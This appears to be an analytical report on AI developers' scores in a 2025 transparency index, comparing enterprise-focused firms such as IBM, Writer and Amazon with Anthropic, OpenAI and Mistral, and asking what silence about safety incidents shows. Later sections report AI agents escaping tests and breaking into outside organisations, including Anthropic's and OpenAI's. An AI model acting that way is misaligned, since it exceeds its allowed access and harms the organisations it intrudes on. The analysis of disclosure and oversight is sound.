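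Corporate buyers have good reason to ask about training data. If a developer trained its model on pirated books, a customer could face a copyright claim over the output, the one risk that Amazon's standard contract covers without a cap. But a list of data sources doesn't help anyone discover that a developer skipped a safety test.

Three other groups of questions relate more closely to broken safety promises. They cover how a developer tests for risks, what safeguards it has built into the model, and how it monitors the model after release. The table shows the published percentages converted to points.

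| | All questions (of 100) | Training data and computing power (of 26) | Risks (of 5) | Safeguards (of 5) | Monitoring after release (of 7) | Last three columns (of 17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 26 | 5 | 4 | 7 | 16 |
| Writer | 72 | 18 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 13 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 11 |
| Amazon | 39 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| Anthropic | 46 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 11 |
| Google | 41 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
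| OpenAI | 35 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 12 |
| Meta | 31 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Mistral | 18 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

OpenAI's total score is less than half of Writer's, but OpenAI scored higher than Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon on the 17 questions closest to safety. On those questions, the business-focused firms other than IBM average 10 points, while OpenAI and Anthropic average 11.5. With IBM included, the business-focused group averages 11.5 points and the other nine companies average about 4, but much of this gap comes from Alibaba, Midjourney and xAI, which got no points, and DeepSeek, which got two.

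The results on individual questions are similar. Only AI21 Labs, IBM, Anthropic and OpenAI tested for most of their listed risks before release and published the results at the time. Only IBM, Anthropic and OpenAI published measurements of how well their safeguards work. So selling to businesses seems to make developers more open about how they built their models, but it has a much less reliable effect on how open they are about the models' dangers.

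IBM's perfect mark for risks is less impressive than it looks. The results it supplied include scores for an eight-billion-parameter Granite model on seven kinds of harm, including explicit content, discrimination, violence and leaks of personal information. None is specifically about weapons or hacking, though one of them, "harmful information", might include some of either. A company gets the point for risk testing if it publishes results for most of the risks on its own list, so a short list of everyday harms can earn full marks. Amazon published its tests on weapons, hacking and automated research but got no point, because its list also included fairness, robustness and privacy, for which it gave no figures.

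IBM may also have less reason for secrecy. It estimates that its eight-billion-parameter Granite 3 model cost about $10 million in total, which is small by current standards. Google told the index that publishing details such as training compute could help competitors and people with bad intentions. A developer whose models are far from the frontier can publish how it built them with much less concern about either. IBM's openness is therefore better evidence that business-focused firms can be open than that they would be if their models were dangerous.

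The index also weakens the case that IBM broke its Seoul promise, which METR's list of published safety policies suggested by omitting IBM. Wan and colleagues gave IBM every point in the group of questions on releasing models, one of which is whether the company discloses the thresholds at which it considers a risk too high. IBM therefore probably has thresholds of some kind. The question isn't settled, because the index doesn't cover whether the thresholds concern severe risks or whether IBM published them before the Seoul deadline.

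### Credit for not knowing

Writer earned all five points for disclosing data about how people use its model. Yet Wan and colleagues found that no company published detailed figures on how much people use its main model. The two results are compatible because the 2025 index gives credit to a developer that says it lacks the information and explains who has it. IBM and Writer both said they lack key information from the organisations that deploy their models.

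IBM and Amazon report the same rule. According to Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, IBM got a point for saying that it doesn't collect prompts from watsonx, its AI platform for businesses, to train Granite. Amazon got one for identifying where it has usage data, and said that the Nova developers get none from Bedrock.

It is fair to credit these answers, since they tell buyers something useful. But a developer can then score well on transparency by explaining clearly that it can't see what its customers do. Failures are least likely to reach the developer or the public when the developer can't see this.

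### Amazon's answers about incidents and outside tests

Amazon is the only one of the three main enterprise developers in the 2025 edition, and its answers concern Nova Premier. It got the point for reporting security incidents because it publishes bulletins and tells outsiders how to report a flaw. It got no point for reporting misuse, meaning the use of a model to cause harm. Amazon offers a form for reporting suspected abuse, but Stanford CRFM found no policy on when it would tell the public about such a case. In its answers to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, Amazon confirms that it uses incident reports to identify risks.

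Amazon named more outside testers than its published evaluation of Nova Premier discussed. Besides Nemesys and METR, they include the consultancy Deloitte, which tested the model's scientific knowledge related to biological weapons, and ActiveFence and Innodata, which tried to make the model misbehave. Amazon got the point for naming its contractors but not the one for outside testing before release, because it hadn't disclosed the terms, such as who decides whether to publish the results. Readers of Amazon's safety reports therefore can't tell whether a tester with worse findings would have been free to disclose them.

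Amazon also pays outsiders who report flaws, including flaws in its models, through a bounty programme. Participants must agree not to share their findings with anyone but Amazon. Taken literally, this means that a researcher who discovers that a Nova model helps with malware and reports it through the programme can never publish the discovery. Amazon still got a point for its disclosure policy because the criterion was whether outsiders have a clear process for reporting flaws, and they do. Security researchers can report a flaw to Amazon in other ways and then publish it, but the bounty gives them a financial reason to use the programme instead.

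Amazon also earned a point for saying that it didn't coordinate evaluations of the model with any government body, because a clear no is enough to score on the index. Elsewhere Amazon lists the American government's AI testing centre among the bodies it works with, so the answer may cover only evaluations of released models.

In 2024 Amazon told the index that it would notify customers of new versions of its Titan models and give them time to move. In 2025 it said that it doesn't publicly disclose how it handles versions of its Nova models, although Bedrock labels each model with its life-cycle stage. Amazon may still give customers the same notice. But if a new Nova version broke a hospital's software without warning, Amazon would not have broken a public promise like the one it made for Titan.

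Questions can also lead a company to disclose more. Amazon at first did not answer the question about the stages of Nova Premier's release, but it later added that outside customers had used the model in a private test for four to five weeks before general release.

### Microsoft and Cohere declined

In 2025, Wan and colleagues asked 23 companies to submit reports answering the same questions. Seven (30%) agreed, down from 74% the year before. Microsoft, Cohere, Adobe, Apple, Baidu, Nvidia and 01.AI declined, and Stability AI and Zhipu AI didn't reply.

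One of the companies that declined said that this type of transparency isn't appropriate for enterprise-focused companies. Another said that it doesn't regard itself as an AI developer, and a third said that its team was too busy. Wan and colleagues don't say which company gave which reason, so it would be unfair to attribute the first to Cohere or Microsoft. But at least one company thinks that selling to businesses is a reason to tell the public less, a view that IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs evidently don't share.

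The researchers also scored six companies that hadn't submitted reports, writing the reports themselves from public documents. They chose Anthropic and xAI because both are at the technical frontier, DeepSeek and Alibaba as leading Chinese developers, Midjourney for its image model, and Mistral to represent Europe. Microsoft and Cohere, which declined to submit reports, weren't scored because they didn't fit any of these descriptions well enough.

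Submitting their own reports probably spared these developers a low score. The seven companies that Stanford CRFM (2025) lists as having done so average 54 points, while the six others average 25. Some of the difference arises because a company that fills in the form can release information that nobody outside could have found, and some probably arises because secretive companies are less willing to fill it in.

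All four business-focused firms wrote their own reports, which accounts for part of their lead. The lead is 39 points over all the other companies and 32 points over the three others that wrote their own reports (Google, OpenAI and Meta). Leaving out Microsoft and Cohere could have affected the lead more. If the researchers had scored them from public documents and each had got 25, the business-focused average would have been about 54 instead of 68, though either company might have scored higher.

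The scores also depend on how much effort a company puts into its responses. AI21 Labs gained 19 points in the review stage, when companies could correct their scores and add information, and would otherwise have finished on 47. Almost all of IBM's answers followed the format of the researchers' sample answers. Neither company did anything wrong, but an index that rewards careful answers will favour firms used to filling in questionnaires for corporate buyers.

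In 2023 the researchers graded ten companies from public information. Cohere scored close to the average of 37, in the same group as Google and Anthropic, while Amazon got 12, the lowest score in the index's history. By 2025 Amazon had risen to 39, mainly because of a jump in 2024, when companies began submitting their own reports. Only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same in 2025, so small differences between years are not meaningful. But Amazon's rise makes it likely that it had earlier failed to publish some things it was willing to disclose, and the same could be true of Cohere now.

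### Anthropic, with business customers and a long record

Anthropic sells to businesses and also has an app for the public, so Wan and colleagues place it in the mixed group. It didn't submit its own report in 2025, but it worked through the researchers' draft with them and came fourth, with 46 points. It answered 27 of the 100 questions by saying the information was proprietary.

Anthropic is open about different things than Writer is. It earned at most three of the 34 points on what goes into its model, but full marks on its policies for how people may use Claude and how Claude should behave. It also discloses a lot about its tests. Outsiders can later compare what it says about its rules and tests with what it does, which gives them more chances to find discrepancies than a list of training data would.

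Two episodes in 2026 added to Anthropic's record. In February it removed its safety policy's pledge to pause development. In July it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests.

The February change was easy to spot because Anthropic had published a definite pledge, and anyone could compare the old policy with the new one. Microsoft's smaller retreat in its own framework that month was just as easy to find, but the scorecard that criticised Anthropic doesn't grade Microsoft.

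Openly removing a promise isn't a lapse unless the company had also promised to keep it. People recorded the removal as a retreat, but a company can only retreat from a promise it has made, and Cohere's framework had no pledge of this kind to remove.

The July episode became public because Anthropic disclosed that its AI had broken into real organisations. Outsiders would have had trouble working this out by themselves, because an organisation can notice an intruder on its network without knowing that an AI model was responsible, let alone whose. Interest in the subject was also high because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face earlier that month, but this affected how many people heard about Anthropic's disclosure more than whether there was one. The event was an incident regardless of what Anthropic had promised, but it was also a lapse only if the company had publicly promised to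 contain its models in tests.

Anthropic's sales to businesses didn't hide either episode, but neither became public through a customer. This is consistent with the failures at Microsoft, Amazon and Cohere that came out in other ways. The important factors seem to be that Anthropic writes definite promises, builds very capable models and sometimes reports its own failures, all of which a company could do while selling only to businesses.

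The comparison also gives the lower-risk explanation some support. A model has to be good at hacking before it can break into anyone's systems by accident. Judging by Amazon's own hacking tests, Nova 2.0 Lite probably couldn't have done what Anthropic's models did. Amazon's 2025 models may have no such recorded incident because they weren't good enough at hacking to cause one. The same can't be assumed about Ergo or Microsoft's MDASH system, which has 100 or more agents.

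### Mistral, which says little and gets graded anyway

Mistral scored 18, down from 55 in 2024. It is a useful example of a developer that discloses very little, although it isn't purely an enterprise developer, since it has a consumer app as well as a service that other companies' software can call. It got no points for disclosing what goes into its model, none for risks, one of five for safeguards and three of seven for monitoring after release. Wan and colleagues also found no risk thresholds.

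Some of the drop has innocent causes. Mistral wrote its own report in 2024, but the researchers wrote it in 2025, and the questions became stricter. Mistral's main model also changed from one with downloadable weights to Mistral Medium 3, whose weights are private. But Anthropic also stopped writing its own report and lost only five points, though it helped with the draft more than most developers did. Mistral seems to have become less open as well as less cooperative.

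Mistral discloses little, but its record still includes an F on the Future of Life Institute's scorecard and an apparent failure to publish the framework it promised at Seoul. Noticing these required no inside information.

Like Mistral, Cohere is a smaller developer outside the United States with a weak safety framework. But Cohere published its framework on time, and scorecards don't reserve a place for a Canadian company as they do for a European one. The difference between their public records therefore reflects partly conduct and partly geography.

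A developer that tested its models thoroughly but published none of the results would get the same marks in the index as one that had tested nothing, so Mistral's 18 points aren't evidence that its models are dangerous. Mistral is the only company in the index headquartered in the European Union, and it has signed the EU's code of practice for AI developers, so the European regulator may see more than the public does.

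### What silence about test incidents can show

Anthropic and OpenAI have both told the public that their models attacked other organisations. A similar announcement from Amazon, Microsoft or Cohere would be strong evidence that such events happen there too. The lack of an announcement is much weaker evidence that they don't, and its strength depends on how likely these companies would be to disclose such an event.

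Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company had a 20% chance of a serious incident during its tests last year. If companies disclose half of such incidents, hearing nothing lowers the chance to about 11%. If they disclose only one in ten, hearing nothing lowers it only to about 18%, so it is very weak evidence that no incident occurred.

The transparency index can't supply the missing number. It defines a security incident as an outside threat affecting the model, and a misuse incident as somebody using the model to do harm. When a developer's own agents escape from a test and break into another company, the event fits neither definition, because nobody attacked the model or meant to misuse it. Even IBM, which got full marks on both questions, hasn't necessarily said whether it would disclose such an event. The researchers wrote the questions in early 2025, more than a year before the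 attack on Hugging Face.

Amazon published its agents' unsafe behaviour in simulated projects, which a company determined to look good would not have done. But a simulation can't harm anyone outside it, so publishing those results doesn't prove that Amazon would announce a real break-in.

It would help more to ask companies directly whether any of their models has entered an outside system without permission during development or testing than to search again for announcements. A company can answer that question yes or no. If it says no and a breach later comes to light, it will have made a false public statement, which reporters can write about much more easily than silence. If it refuses to answer, the refusal is on the record, as Microsoft's and Cohere's refusals to take part in the 2025 index are.
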